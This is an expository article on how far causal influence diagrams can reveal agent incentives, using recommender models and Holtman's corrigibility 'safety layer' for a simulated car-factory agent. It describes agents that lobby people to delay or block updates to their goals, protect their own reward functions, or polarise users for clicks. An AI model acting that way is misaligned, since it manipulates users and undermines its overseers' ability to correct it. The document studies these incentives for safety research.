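# Limits of causal influence diagrams for telling apart agents with different incentives

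## Causal influence diagrams and what they can say about incentives

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent the agent's decisions, the quantity the agent maximises and other relevant variables. Arrows into a decision represent information the agent has when it decides, and all other arrows represent causal influence. AI safety researchers use the arrows to infer an agent's incentives without having to look inside the agent. They worry mostly about incentives to influence something as a means to an end. For a system rewarded for clicks, for example, the easiest way to get more clicks may be to change the user's political opinions.

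The diagrams combine influence diagrams, which decision analysts developed in the 1970s and 1980s to help people choose well, with the theory of cause and effect that the computer scientist Judea Pearl built on graphs. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, turned this combination into a method for finding incentives. *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and co-authors, then introduced the instrumental control incentive, which is central to what follows. The formalism is still in use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states its problem in CIDs, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) develops a closely related formalism with explicit constraints on what the agent may choose.

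An arrow in a causal influence diagram shows that one variable may affect another, but not the formula, the size of the effect, or whether the effect is an increase or a decrease. The central question is how much one can learn about an agent's incentives from a diagram without these details, and a small example is enough to raise it.

### From a decision process to a causal model

A recommender picks posts for a user. Its choice $D$ is 0 for neutral posts and 1 for polarising ones. The user's opinion after reading them is $O$, with 1 for a polarised opinion, and $U$ is the number of clicks. The designers want the system to get clicks, but not by changing what people believe.

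In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from reward, and the usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state given the current state and action), a reward function and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. For the recommender, the state is the user's opinion, the action is the batch of posts and the reward is the number of clicks. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. An optimal policy maximises expected reward.

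A plain MDP specifies transition probabilities and rewards but treats the state as a single unit, so it doesn't separate the part of the state that causes clicks from the part that merely changes alongside it. A structural causal model (SCM) gives each variable it explains a separate function. It also has a background variable for each explained variable, which represents unmodelled factors, and a probability distribution over the background variables. All the randomness comes from the background variables, so once their values are fixed, the functions determine everything else.

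Suppose that nine in ten users adopt the tone of what they read and one in ten is a contrarian who adopts the opposite tone. The background variable for $O$ is whether the user is a contrarian. Polarising posts then leave 90% of users polarised, and neutral posts leave 10% polarised.

An intervention replaces the rule that sets a variable and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The new rule may be a constant, which Pearl writes $do(O=0)$, or another function, in which case the intervention is called soft. Intervening differs from observing. Someone who observes that a user has a neutral opinion can infer that the posts were probably neutral, but setting the opinion to neutral gives no information about the posts, because the intervention cuts the arrow from posts to opinion.

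SCMs also answer counterfactual questions, which experiments often cannot. Carey (2024) shows this in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* with a sprinkler and a lawn, and the same point applies to the recommender. In a different population, 80% of users might follow the tone of the posts, 10% end up polarised whatever they read, and 10% never do. An experiment that assigns posts at random would give the same results as before, with 90% of users polarised after polarising posts and 10% after neutral ones. But the populations differ in how many of the users who became polarised after reading polarising posts would have stayed neutral if they had read neutral ones. All of them would have in the first population, which consists of contrarians and followers, compared with eight in nine in the second.

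### Adding the agent

A structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim") adds an agent to an SCM. It marks some variables as decisions and others as utilities, and lists what the agent observes at each decision. The decisions have no functions until the agent's policy supplies them. With a policy in place, the SCIM becomes an ordinary SCM, so every probability, intervention and counterfactual in it has a definite value. An optimal policy maximises expected total utility.

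A CID is a SCIM without its functions and probabilities. The recommender's CID has three arrows: posts to opinion, opinion to clicks, and posts directly to clicks. By convention, decisions are drawn as rectangles and utilities as diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper distinguishes a "CID graph", which has only the structure, from a "CID model", which also has the probabilities. More recent papers sometimes use "CID" for both. The distinction matters because, as *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains for causal models in general, the diagram shows only which inputs the functions may use, and many SCMs are equally compatible with the same diagram. An MDP can serve as a template for such a diagram.

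### The instrumental control incentive

An optimal policy usually changes many things in the world, and only some of those changes help the agent get utility. The instrumental control incentive is meant to pick out the changes that help. It also requires that the agent can cause them, unlike the older concept of value of control, which includes variables the agent would benefit from setting even if it can't.

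The definition rests on a nested counterfactual, a hypothetical inside a hypothetical. For the user's opinion one computes it as follows.

1. Take an optimal policy and let the model run, which gives the actual posts, opinion and clicks.
2. For the same user, with the same background factors, work out the opinion that some other choice of posts $d$ would have produced. Write it $O_d$.
3. Return to the actual run. Leave the actual posts in place, put $O_d$ where the actual opinion was, and compute the clicks. Write the result $U_{O_d}$.

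So the alternative decision reaches the clicks only by way of the opinion. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$, in a given decision context $\mathbf{pa}^D$ (the values the agent observes), if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D]$$

for some alternative decision $d$. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) spells out these quantifiers. In Pearl's vocabulary the difference between the two sides is a natural indirect effect, the part of a cause's effect that travels through one intermediate variable.

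In the persuasion model, one user in ten is again a contrarian, and clicks follow the formula $U = 10 + 5O - D$. A polarised user clicks five more times, but polarising posts are slightly off-putting and reduce clicks by one. Neutral posts get $10 + 5 \times 0.1 = 10.5$ clicks on average and polarising posts get $10 + 5 \times 0.9 - 1 = 13.5$, so the optimal policy is to polarise. If the recommender showed polarising posts but each user had the opinion that neutral posts would have produced, expected clicks would fall to $10 + 5 \times 0.1 - 1 = 9.5$. Since 9.5 differs from 13.5, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

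Everitt, Fox and colleagues offer a more intuitive reading in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. It supposes that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through the variable in question and one that affects it in every other way. The agent has the incentive if changing the first copy changes utility. In the persuasion model, switching that copy from polarising to neutral reduces the number of clicks by four.

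### The path criterion

One can apply the graphical test without the numbers. A CID with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node, where $X$ may be the utility node itself. In the recommender's diagram, such a path runs from posts through opinion to clicks, so the diagram admits the incentive on opinion and, trivially, on clicks.

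A diagram admits an incentive when at least one SCIM that fits it has the incentive (some papers write "is compatible with" instead of "admits"), while a particular SCIM either has the incentive or lacks it. The "if and only if" therefore combines two claims of very different strength, which logicians call soundness and completeness.

Soundness means that a missing path rules the incentive out in every SCIM that fits the diagram. If the path is missing, either the decision cannot affect $X$, so $X_d$ is the actual value of $X$, or $X$ cannot affect utility, so replacing $X$ with $X_d$ leaves utility unchanged. In both cases $U_{X_d}$ equals $U$ for every setting of the background variables, so the two expectations are equal. For example, Carey's fuller version of the recommender adds a node for the user's opinion before any posts arrive. No path leads from the decision to this node, so the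 recommender cannot have an instrumental control incentive on it, whatever the formula for clicks.

Completeness is a much weaker guarantee. Whenever the path exists, some SCIM on that diagram has the incentive, so no test that uses the graph alone could be sharper. To prove this, Carey constructs one such SCIM. The decision is 0 or 1, every variable along the path copies its predecessor, and all other variables are 0. For the recommender, that means $O = D$ and $U = O$. The optimal decision is 1, which yields a utility of 1, and the nested counterfactual with $d = 0$ yields 0, so the incentive is present. But the direct arrow from posts to clicks has no effect in this model, and real recommenders need not resemble it.

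Another SCIM, which we call the bait model, has the same diagram but lacks the incentive. The users are the same as before, and only the formula for clicks changes, to $U = 10 + 6D + 5O(1-D)$. Polarising posts now get 16 clicks from each user regardless of opinion, as lurid headlines might. Opinion still matters for neutral posts, which get 10 clicks from a neutral user and 15 from a polarised one.

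| | Persuasion model | Bait model |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for clicks | $10 + 5O - D$ | $10 + 6D + 5O(1-D)$ |
| Expected clicks, neutral posts | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Expected clicks, polarising posts | 13.5 | 16 |
| Polarising posts, with the opinion neutral posts would have produced | 9.5 | 16 |
| Users polarised under the optimal policy | 90% | 90% |
| Instrumental control incentive on opinion | present | absent |

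All three arrows represent real effects in both models: posts affect opinion, and both posts and opinion affect clicks. Both recommenders choose polarising posts and leave nine users in ten polarised. But the change of opinion brings in the clicks only in the persuasion model. In the bait model it is a side effect, for which Carey has a separate concept, the impact incentive. The CID is the same for both models, so the path criterion gives the same result, "admits", for both.

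The bait model is arguably contrived, since it needs opinion to make exactly no difference to clicks on polarising posts. If polarised users gave those posts even a hundredth of a click more, the two expectations would differ by 0.008 and there would be an incentive under the definition. Almost every SCIM with the path may well have the incentive in this technical sense. Carey leaves this open but suggests a way to prove it, by analogy with a known theorem that variables are statistically dependent in almost all models if the graph allows them to be. But such a proof would not help much here, because incentives worth 0.008 clicks and four clicks would both count as present, and Carey is explicit that the graphical criteria don't show how strong an incentive is.

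*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines a related concept, intention, whose graphical criteria are those of the instrumental control incentive, so the same path test applies. Roughly, an agent intends to influence a variable if it would have been content with another policy had the effect on that variable been guaranteed anyway. If 90% of users in the persuasion model were guaranteed to end up polarised regardless of the posts, neutral posts would earn 14.5 clicks against 13.5 for polarising ones. The recommender would switch, so the influence was intentional. In the bait model, neutral posts would also earn 14.5, but this is less than 16, so the recommender would not switch. It would not switch with the extra hundredth of a click either, although the instrumental control incentive would then be present. The two definitions can therefore disagree about a particular agent even though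 they share a graphical criterion.

### One decision or many

The proofs of the path criterion cover diagrams with a single decision, but that decision can determine many acts. *Agent Incentives*, for example, treats the choice of a policy in an MDP as a single decision. For a recommender that serves a user every day for a month, $D$ can be the whole rule that turns each day's observations into that day's posts. The diagram then has nodes for the user's opinion and clicks on each day, and the path test applies as before.

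Everitt and colleagues point out that combining all the choices into one node makes it impossible to tell which choice an incentive belongs to, and that it works only where there is a single agent. The alternative is to analyse one decision at a time and hold the others fixed. This keeps the detail but assumes that the agent's other choices would not adapt to the hypothetical change, which is often untrue.

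Carey uses a combination lock that opens on 9-9 to show that whether an incentive exists at one decision can depend on the policy at another. If the agent enters 9 as the first digit, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second, because only another 9 opens the lock. If it enters 8, the second digit makes no difference, so it has no such incentive. Carey therefore distinguishes incentives that hold under all policies, under all optimal policies, under at least one optimal policy, or under at least one policy of any kind. The graphical test is sound for all four. If every decision except one is replaced with an ordinary chance node, and no path then runs from the remaining decision through the variable to utility, none of the four kinds of incentive exists at that decision.

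### Why draw the arrows at all

Everitt, Carey and their co-authors make a good case that behavioural data can't replace the diagram, even though the persuasion and bait models share one. For most kinds of incentive, they argue, no amount of data on what happens to posts, opinions and clicks under many different policies is enough.

An example in the supplementary material to Carey's thesis can be adapted to the recommender. Let opinion copy the posts exactly, $O = D$, and compare two formulas for clicks, $U = O + D$ and $U = 2D$. With either formula, neutral posts lead to a neutral opinion and no clicks, and polarising posts lead to a polarised opinion and two clicks, so the joint distributions are identical under any policy. But if we keep the polarising posts and set the opinion to what neutral posts would have produced, $U = O + D$ gives one click while $U = 2D$ still gives two. The recommender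 has an instrumental control incentive on opinion under $U = O + D$ and none under $U = 2D$. Here the diagrams do differ, because only the diagram for $U = O + D$ has an arrow from opinion to clicks.

Older work on influence diagrams used a weaker notion of causality, which mainly concerned the effects of the decision itself. Under that notion, the diagram without the arrow would have been acceptable for either recommender. Everitt and colleagues therefore require every arrow in a CID to be causal. For incentives in general, they rely on a result by Miller and co-authors to conclude that a causal model is "strictly necessary" for a full incentive analysis, though they leave exactly which incentives the result extends to for future work. For the instrumental control incentive, the two formulas already show that it cannot be inferred from the outcomes of policies alone.

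People often know a system's causal structure long before they know its parameters. An engineer who decides what a recommender observes and what it is rewarded for has already determined several of the diagram's arrows, and can check for a path without estimating how persuadable the users are. If there is no path, that answer holds for every possible population of users. If there is one, the engineer can look for a design without it, such as a reward that ignores changes of opinion, or collect data to estimate the parameters. Carey regards knowledge of structure without exact parameters as the ideal use for the criteria, and concedes that they are less suitable when nobody knows the causal structure or when experimental data are so plentiful that one could compute the property of interest directly, without the diagram.

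## Two factory agents that share one diagram

The bait model is contrived, but the same limit applies to a serious proposal for a safer agent. Koen Holtman, an independent researcher, designed a reward function to stop an agent from interfering when people change its goals. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), Holtman then drew a causal influence diagram of the agent and found that the diagram fits an agent without the safeguard equally well.

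### Goals that people can update

People who write a reward function for a powerful agent will make mistakes, and they will want to correct them after switching the agent on. Holtman gives them an input terminal through which they can upload a new reward function at any time. But the agent may gain by interfering. If it foresees that the new function will bring in less reward, it does better by delaying the upload. It would do better still if it could persuade people to upload a function that returns enormous rewards. Designers could penalize manipulation, but Holtman expects an agent with that much to gain to find loopholes in the penalties. The design instead tries to remove what the agent gains by interfering.

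It uses a payload reward function inside a container reward function. The payload expresses the goals that people uploaded most recently, so it changes with every update. The agent maximises the container, which stays the same for the agent's whole life and uses the payload currently in force to calculate the reward at each step. A salesperson's contract that sets commission "at current rates" has the same structure, since the rates can change while the contract stays the same.

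Holtman models the agent and its world as an MDP whose state has three parts, written together as $ipx$:

- $i$ is the signal now coming from the terminal, which is the current payload reward function itself.
- $p$ is the signal from one step earlier.
- $x$ is the rest of the world, including what people think and the physical condition of the terminal.

The state includes $p$, a record of the previous payload, so that the reward function can still refer to the old goals at the step where new ones take effect. A constraint on the terminal, C1, keeps this record accurate by setting $p$ at the next step equal to the current $i$.

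With a prime marking the next state, the baseline agent's container reward function is

$$R_{\text{baseline}}(ipx, i'p'x') = i(x,x').$$

The agent simply gets whatever the current payload awards for the change in the world from $x$ to $x'$. The safety-layer agent gets the same amount plus a balancing term:

$$R_{\text{sl}}(ipx, i'p'x') = i(x,x') + V^*_p(ipx) - V^*_i(ipx).$$

$V^*$ is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent can expect from a given state onward. The subscript shows which reward function is used. So $V^*_p(ipx)$ is the most an agent could expect from the present state if the previous payload determined its rewards forever, whatever happened at the terminal. $V^*_i(ipx)$ is the same quantity with the current payload determining the rewards instead.

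At most steps, nobody has just uploaded anything, so $i$ and $p$ are the same function and the balancing term is zero. At the step where an update takes effect, $i$ is the new payload and $p$ is still the old one. The balancing term then gives the agent a one-time reward equal to what it could have obtained under the old goals minus what it can obtain under the new ones. This reward is negative if the agent can obtain more under the new goals. One step later, $p$ equals $i$ and the term is zero again.

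### The car factory

Holtman compares the two agents by putting each in charge of a simulated car factory for 25 steps. The initial payload awards 2 for every new petrol car and 1 for every new electric car. People gradually turn against petrol cars and, if the agent doesn't interfere, upload a new payload just after its sixth action. The new payload awards −2 for a petrol car and still 1 for an electric one. At each step, the agent can take one of three actions.

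| Action | Reward under the old payload | Reward under the new payload | Effect on the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build 10 petrol cars | 20 | −20 | none |
| Build 10 electric cars | 10 | 10 | none |
| Build 9 petrol cars and lobby | 18 | −18 | comes $L$ steps later |

The number $L$ is the agent's lobbying power. With $L = 0.5$, for example, the agent must lobby twice to get one full step of delay.

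The baseline agent gives up 2 each time it lobbies, because it builds nine petrol cars instead of ten. It gains 10 from each step of delay, because it earns 20 from petrol cars in that step instead of 10 from electric ones. One step of delay takes $1/L$ lobbying actions, so if we ignore discounting, sustained lobbying is profitable when $2/L$ is less than 10, or $L$ is above 0.2. An agent with a lower $L$ can still profit from lobbying once because, judging by its output, the simulator rounds a fraction of a step's delay up to a whole step.

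Holtman computed optimal behaviour for a range of values of $L$. The baseline agent's action traces, which also appear in Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020), are as follows.

| $L$ | Lobbying actions | When the update comes | Steps spent on electric cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | after action 6 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 1 | after action 7 | 18 |
| 0.4 | 8 | after action 10 | 15 |
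| 0.6 | 12 | after action 14 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 23 | after action 25 | 0 |
| 1 | 19 | after action 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | never | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | never | 0 |

In every row, the safety-layer agent makes petrol cars for six steps before the update and electric cars for nineteen steps after it. It never lobbies, which is how Holtman defines perfect safety in this toy world. The two agents behave identically at $L = 0$, so nobody watching the factory could tell them apart until the agent had some influence over people.

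The amount of lobbying rises and then falls as $L$ grows. An agent with $L = 0.8$ lobbies at 23 of its 25 steps to delay the update until the last car is finished, while an agent with $L = 5$ needs only four lobbying actions to prevent the update altogether. With $L = 0.2$, the agent waits until its sixth action to lobby, the last point at which lobbying helps, because discounting makes a later loss weigh less. Discounting also explains why the agent with $L = 0.6$ stops short of the longest delay it could achieve. A fifteenth petrol step would take two more lobbying actions, one of them at the very start. With a discount factor of 0.9, the one Holtman used, the agent would lose a total of 2.51 through those two actions and gain 2.29 in return.

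### From a hand-tuned reward to a computed one

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* also tries a cruder way of stopping the lobbying, which shows what the balancing term is for. It keeps $L$ at 0.6 and changes only the reward for an electric car after the update. With a reward of 1.5, the agent still lobbies for a later update, and with 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier one, which this version of the factory also allows. The lobbying disappears only at exactly 2, where electric cars after the update are worth as much as petrol cars before it. Someone has to build that number into the reward function before the agent starts, because if people waited until the update to choose it, the agent could lobby them about the choice.

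Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already proposed a solution in work on "indifference" methods that goes back to 2010. The agent can calculate the right balance itself when the change happens. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the calculation for an agent that switches from a reward function $R$ to another, $R'$. Just after the switch, the agent receives a corrective reward equal to the best total it could still have expected under $R$ minus the total it expects under $R'$. Adding the first total compensates for the rewards the agent loses through the switch, and subtracting the second removes any benefit from having prepared for $R'$ in advance. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent maximises $R$ until the switch and $R'$ after it.

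Their example is a robot at a concert venue that first hands out "18 and over" wristbands at the door and later earns reward by serving drinks to people who wear one. A robot that maximises the sum of the two rewards gives everybody a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. With the corrective reward, it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and later still serves anyone wearing one. Holtman's balancing term applies the same idea to updates that people can make at any time and in any direction. *Human Control* (2023) describes the shutdown version of the method as a "carefully tuned compensatory reward" that leaves the agent with no incentive either to seek shutdown or to avoid it.

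Indifference is weaker than a commitment to leave the terminal alone. In another variant of the factory, the agent can press the update button itself or disable it. The corrected agent does neither if these actions lower its car output at that step by 1%, but is willing to do either if they raise it by 1%. Holtman therefore recommends building the agent and the button so that interference always uses up resources. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out a related weakness: an agent would lose no expected reward by deleting its own corrective reward. They suggest subtracting very slightly less than the full expectation under $R'$ to make the arrangement more stable.

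### Why delay is worthless to the safety-layer agent

The balancing term is easiest to follow in a run of three steps, which Holtman works through with a general discount factor $\gamma$. If no update comes, the agent builds petrol cars throughout and its total is

$$20 + 20\gamma + 20\gamma^2.$$

Now suppose that people update the payload after the first step. The agent switches to electric cars and earns 10 at each of the two remaining steps. At the second step it also receives the balancing term. Two more steps of petrol cars under the old payload would have been worth $20\gamma + 20\gamma^2$, and two steps of electric cars under the new one are worth $10\gamma + 10\gamma^2$. The total is

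$$20 + \big[\,10\gamma + (20\gamma + 20\gamma^2) - (10\gamma + 10\gamma^2)\,\big] + 10\gamma^2 = 20 + 20\gamma + 20\gamma^2.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total is 54.2 with or without the update. The baseline agent gets 54.2 if no update comes and $20 + 9 + 8.1 = 37.1$ if one does.

Suppose the agent in this example can lobby at the first step only, and that lobbying postpones the update by one step, to after the second step. The baseline agent gives up 2 immediately and gains 9 at the second step. The safety-layer agent also gives up 2 and earns more from cars at the second step, but its balancing payment shrinks by exactly as much as its car income grows.

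| Total reward, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Baseline agent | Safety-layer agent |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Update after step 1, no lobbying | 37.1 | 54.2 |
| Lobbying at step 1, update after step 2 | 44.1 | 52.2 |

The factory is one instance of a general theorem. Safety property S1 states that in every state

$$\pi^*_{\text{sl}}(ipx) = \pi^*_i(ipx).$$

The safety-layer agent always takes the action that would be optimal if the present payload $i$ stayed fixed forever. The theorem assumes C1 and bounded rewards. It holds for any states, actions and transition probabilities, and any discount factor below 1.

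The proof relies on the claim that the safety-layer agent's expected total in any state equals $V^*_p$, its value under the previous payload. Holtman proves this claim and S1 together by induction on the number of steps left.

1. With no steps left, every value is zero, so the claim holds.
2. Suppose it holds with $n$ steps left, and consider the agent with $n+1$ steps left. Its next state will then be worth $V^*_{p'}$. By C1, $p'$ equals the present $i$, so the next state is worth $V^*_i$ whatever people upload in the meantime.
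3. The balancing term depends only on the present state, so no action can change it and it has no bearing on the choice. The agent is left to maximise the present payload's reward plus a future scored by the present payload. An agent with $i$ fixed for ever would maximise the same sum, which gives S1.
4. The best action yields $V^*_i$, and the balancing term adds $V^*_p - V^*_i$. The sum is $V^*_p$, so the claim also holds with $n+1$ steps left.

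Letting the number of steps grow without limit gives the result for an agent with no fixed end. Before the update, the factory agent therefore plans as though it could keep earning 20 a step from petrol cars forever. Because this plan assumes no update, lobbying has nothing to delay and only costs 2.

Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness". The agent's model of the world predicts the update, but the prediction doesn't affect what the agent does, much as a government office keeps granting a subsidy until the rules change. The blindness can be wasteful. In one simulation the agent has a single chance to stop production for a step and build extra machinery for petrol cars. A baseline agent with $L = 0.2$ invests if the chance comes at step 3, 4 or 5, but not from step 6 on, when it could no longer make up the lost production before the update. The safety-layer agent still invests at step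 6, and the update arrives before it can use the new machinery. In another simulation the safety-layer agent skips the maintenance that would have kept its electric-car machinery working, and after the breakdown it has nothing useful to do. People can correct this by adding to the payload a heavy penalty for losing the ability to build electric cars.

S1 is a theorem about the agent's choices inside a particular model. Hudson (2025) objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that balancing terms work only if the model's states are restricted, much like those of an older method that leave out the agent and its shutdown signals. The objection is partly fair. Holtman's states include the terminal's signals, but the container reward function and the machinery that maximises it lie outside the modelled world, so S1 doesn't cover an agent that could tamper with them. *Corrigibility with Utility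 Preservation* puts the reward function inside the world and finds that the agent usually has an incentive to protect it, though a large enough bribe can lead the agent to give up the correction. S1 also doesn't guarantee that the agent never lobbies. Even the safety-layer agent sometimes lobbies in a second toy world, where people can attack the factory if an update seems to have failed.

### The diagram

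Holtman's diagram covers three steps. At each step $t$ from 0 to 2 there is a decision node $A_t$ for the agent's action and a utility node $R_t$ for its reward. Ordinary nodes $IP_t$ and $X_t$, for $t$ from 0 to 3, stand for the terminal's signals and the rest of the world. The arrows follow from the definitions:

- $IP_t$ and $X_t$ have arrows into $A_t$, because the agent observes the whole state.
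- $IP_t$, $X_t$ and $A_t$ have arrows into $IP_{t+1}$, because the next signals depend on the present ones, on what people decide and on what the agent does.
- $X_t$ and $A_t$ have arrows into $X_{t+1}$. There is no arrow from $IP_t$ to $X_{t+1}$, because Holtman assumes that the signals inside the agent's computer affect the outside world only through its actions.
- $IP_t$, $X_t$ and $X_{t+1}$ have arrows into $R_t$, because the reward depends on the payload and on how the world changes.

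Several directed paths run from a decision through the terminal's signals to a reward. The shortest is $A_0 \to IP_1 \to R_1$, where the action affects the next signal directly. Slower lobbying follows $A_0 \to X_1 \to IP_2 \to R_2$, where the agent changes people's minds, they use the terminal later, and the new payload is used to score the last step. On a third path, $A_0 \to IP_1 \to A_1 \to X_2 \to R_1$, the agent reads its new goals and builds different cars. By the path criterion, the diagram therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on $IP_1$ and on $IP_2$. It rules one out only on $IP_3$, which arrives after the last step and has no arrow into any reward.

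All of this holds for both agents. The baseline agent's reward depends on the current payload and on the change from $x$ to $x'$, so $R_t$ needs arrows from $IP_t$, $X_t$ and $X_{t+1}$. The balancing term depends on $i$, $p$ and $x$, whose nodes already have arrows into $R_t$, so it adds no new ones. Holtman concedes that the diagram "also perfectly models" the baseline agent and so does not show what is special about the safety layer. The peer-reviewed version of the work, *Towards AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), also presents the mapping to a diagram as unfinished.

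Yet the agents differ in the incentive that the diagram is supposed to reveal. In the three-step example with lobbying, with the first action as the decision and the policy for later steps fixed, only the baseline agent has an instrumental control incentive on $IP_1$. Its best first action is to lobby, for a total of 44.1. If it still lobbies but $IP_1$ is set to the signal that building ten petrol cars would have produced, the total falls to 35.1. The safety-layer agent's best first action is to build ten petrol cars, for a total of 54.2. If it still builds them but $IP_1$ is set to the signal that lobbying would have produced, the total remains 54.2.

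A breakdown by reward node shows which fact the diagram omits. Each figure is the change in one discounted reward when an update arrives after the first step, compared with no update.

| Change caused by the update | Baseline agent | Safety-layer agent |
|---|---|---|
| In $R_1$ | −9 | +8.1 |
| In $R_2$ | −8.1 | −8.1 |
| In the total | −17.1 | 0 |

The update affects both of the safety-layer agent's later rewards, so removing any arrow would make the diagram false. The agent is indifferent because the two effects are equal in size and opposite in sign. Arrows show neither size nor sign, so such cancellations are a general problem for causal graphs. The persuasion and bait models differ in another way, because in the bait model opinion has no effect on clicks once the posts are polarising. Here the signal from the terminal matters at every remaining step, and only the sum of the rewards stays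 the same.

### A separate node for the balancing term

An obvious repair is to move the balancing term from $R_t$ to its own utility node, $B_t$, with arrows from $IP_t$ and $X_t$. This doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because an agent in a CID maximises the sum of its utility nodes. The two diagrams now differ, because the baseline agent has no $B_t$.

But the new node only adds a path, $A_0 \to IP_1 \to B_1$, and $A_0 \to IP_1 \to R_1$ is still there. The path criterion therefore gives the same answer as before for both agents. If anything, the safer agent now looks worse, because it has an additional path by which it could profit from influencing the terminal. The diagram still doesn't show that $B_1$ offsets the losses in $R_1$ and $R_2$, which can be seen only from the formulas.

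The presence of $B_t$ in the diagram also does not show that an agent is safe. Suppose an engineer reverses the subtraction by mistake and gives the agent $V^*_i - V^*_p$. The diagram still has the same nodes and arrows. In the three-step run with $\gamma = 0.9$, an update after the first step now reduces the total to 20, compared with 54.2 without an update. This loss of 34.2 is exactly twice the baseline agent's loss, so this agent has twice as much to gain from preventing the update.

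Splitting $IP_t$ into separate nodes for $i$ and $p$ has a similar result. Only the safety-layer agent's reward depends on $p$, so only its diagram has an arrow from $p$ to the reward. The two designs now have different diagrams, but the safer one again has the extra arrow, and the diagram of the agent with the reversed subtraction would have it too.

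## Defining a control incentive with a decision process and with interventions

The two factory agents share a diagram, so a definition that tells them apart has to use formulas and probabilities as well as arrows. Holtman built such a definition from an MDP. Decision analysts, and later the researchers who developed causal influence diagrams, built theirs from interventions. The definitions have a similar form, and Holtman calls them mathematically similar, but they can give different results for the same agent.

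### Changing only the rule behind the terminal

Safety property S1 compares the safety-layer agent with an agent whose payload never changes. Holtman's second property, S2, compares the safety-layer agent with itself in two worlds. Under S2, the agent is "indifferent to who or what controls" the future signals from the terminal.

To make this precise, Holtman splits the transition probabilities into a part that drives the terminal and a part that drives everything else. As before, $i$ is the current payload signal, $p$ the previous one, $x$ the rest of the world and $a$ the action, and primes mark the next step:

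$$P^k(i'p'x' \mid ipx,a)=\begin{cases}P^{Ik}(i'\mid ipx,a)\;P^{X}(x'\mid ipx,a) & \text{if } p'=i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$P^{Ik}$ is the terminal rule, which gives the probability of each next payload signal. $P^X$ covers the rest of the world. The label $k$ is 1 or 2 and distinguishes two worlds with different terminal rules but the same $P^X$. In one world, people might upload the electric-car payload after six steps whatever the agent does. In the other, lobbying might delay them, or a random number generator might pick the payloads. Because the terminal rule may depend on the action, S2 covers both worlds where the agent controls the terminal completely and worlds where it has no influence on it.

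S2 requires that, for every pair of terminal rules and in every state,

$$\pi^{*1}_{\text{sl}}(ipx)=\pi^{*2}_{\text{sl}}(ipx).$$

Here $\pi^{*k}_{\text{sl}}$ is the safety-layer agent's optimal policy in world $k$. The agent computes this policy separately in each world and must choose the same action in all of them.

The baseline agent fails this test in the three-step example. If lobbying postpones the update, its best first action is to lobby, for a total of 44.1 instead of 37.1. If lobbying has no effect on the terminal, it only brings a penalty of 2, so the agent builds ten petrol cars. The safety-layer agent builds ten petrol cars in both cases.

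Holtman proves S2 under two conditions. C1 is the earlier requirement that $p'=i$, which the zero in the formula builds into both worlds. Without it, the safety-layer agent could profit from a false record of the previous payload, because the balancing term compensates it for whatever payload the record shows. C2 is a condition on the rest of the world:

$$P^X(x'\mid i_1p_1x,a)=P^X(x'\mid i_2p_2x,a)\quad\text{for all } i_1,p_1,i_2,p_2.$$

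The world's next state may depend on its current state and on the agent's action. The signals can affect the next state only by changing what the agent does.

The proof starts from S1, the result that the safety-layer agent acts as if its payload were fixed at $i$. Such an agent earns rewards only from changes in $x$, and C2 prevents the signals from affecting $x$. The terminal rule then contributes only probabilities that all multiply the same quantity and add up to 1, so it drops out of the agent's calculation. The full argument, like the one for S1, is an induction on the number of steps left.

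A small change to the factory shows what C2 excludes. Suppose a lamp on the wall lights up when the payload in the agent's computer favours electric cars, and a supplier who sees it stops delivering petrol engines. The signal now affects the world without any action by the agent. S1 still holds, so the agent plans as though it will always be rewarded for petrol cars. But it also foresees that an update will end its supply of petrol engines, so it has a reason to delay the update, and S2 fails.

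In Holtman's reading, $i$ and $p$ are the digital copies of the signals inside the agent's computer, while the physical terminal belongs to $x$. A sensor that reads the copies directly would violate C2, but one that reads the wiring in the terminal would not, even if both sensors always give the same reading. Because the terminal belongs to $x$, S2 doesn't protect its hardware, and an agent that satisfies S2 may still want to take the terminal apart for spare parts. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* describes a modified safety layer for which S2 holds without C2, so C2 isn't essential to the approach.

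The safety-layer agent can also satisfy S2 and still lobby, as it does in Holtman's second toy world. If the agent keeps making petrol cars after an update, people assume a fault and attack the petrol machinery to disable it, normally after three steps. The safety-layer agent would switch to electric cars, so the attack would never happen. But the term $V^*_p$ in its compensation is the value of continuing to make petrol cars, and in that imagined future people do attack. Lobbying delays the imagined attack, which raises the compensation, so the agent lobbies for some intermediate values of lobbying power. This is compatible with S2 because the attack is part of $x$, not the terminal.

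### What control would be worth

Decision analysts had long been interested in a related quantity, the value of control. Shachter and Heckerman's *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (2010) defines it as the most a decision maker should pay "a hypothetical wizard" for the best possible control of an uncertain variable. The wizard can fix the variable at one value or choose the whole rule by which it depends on its causes.

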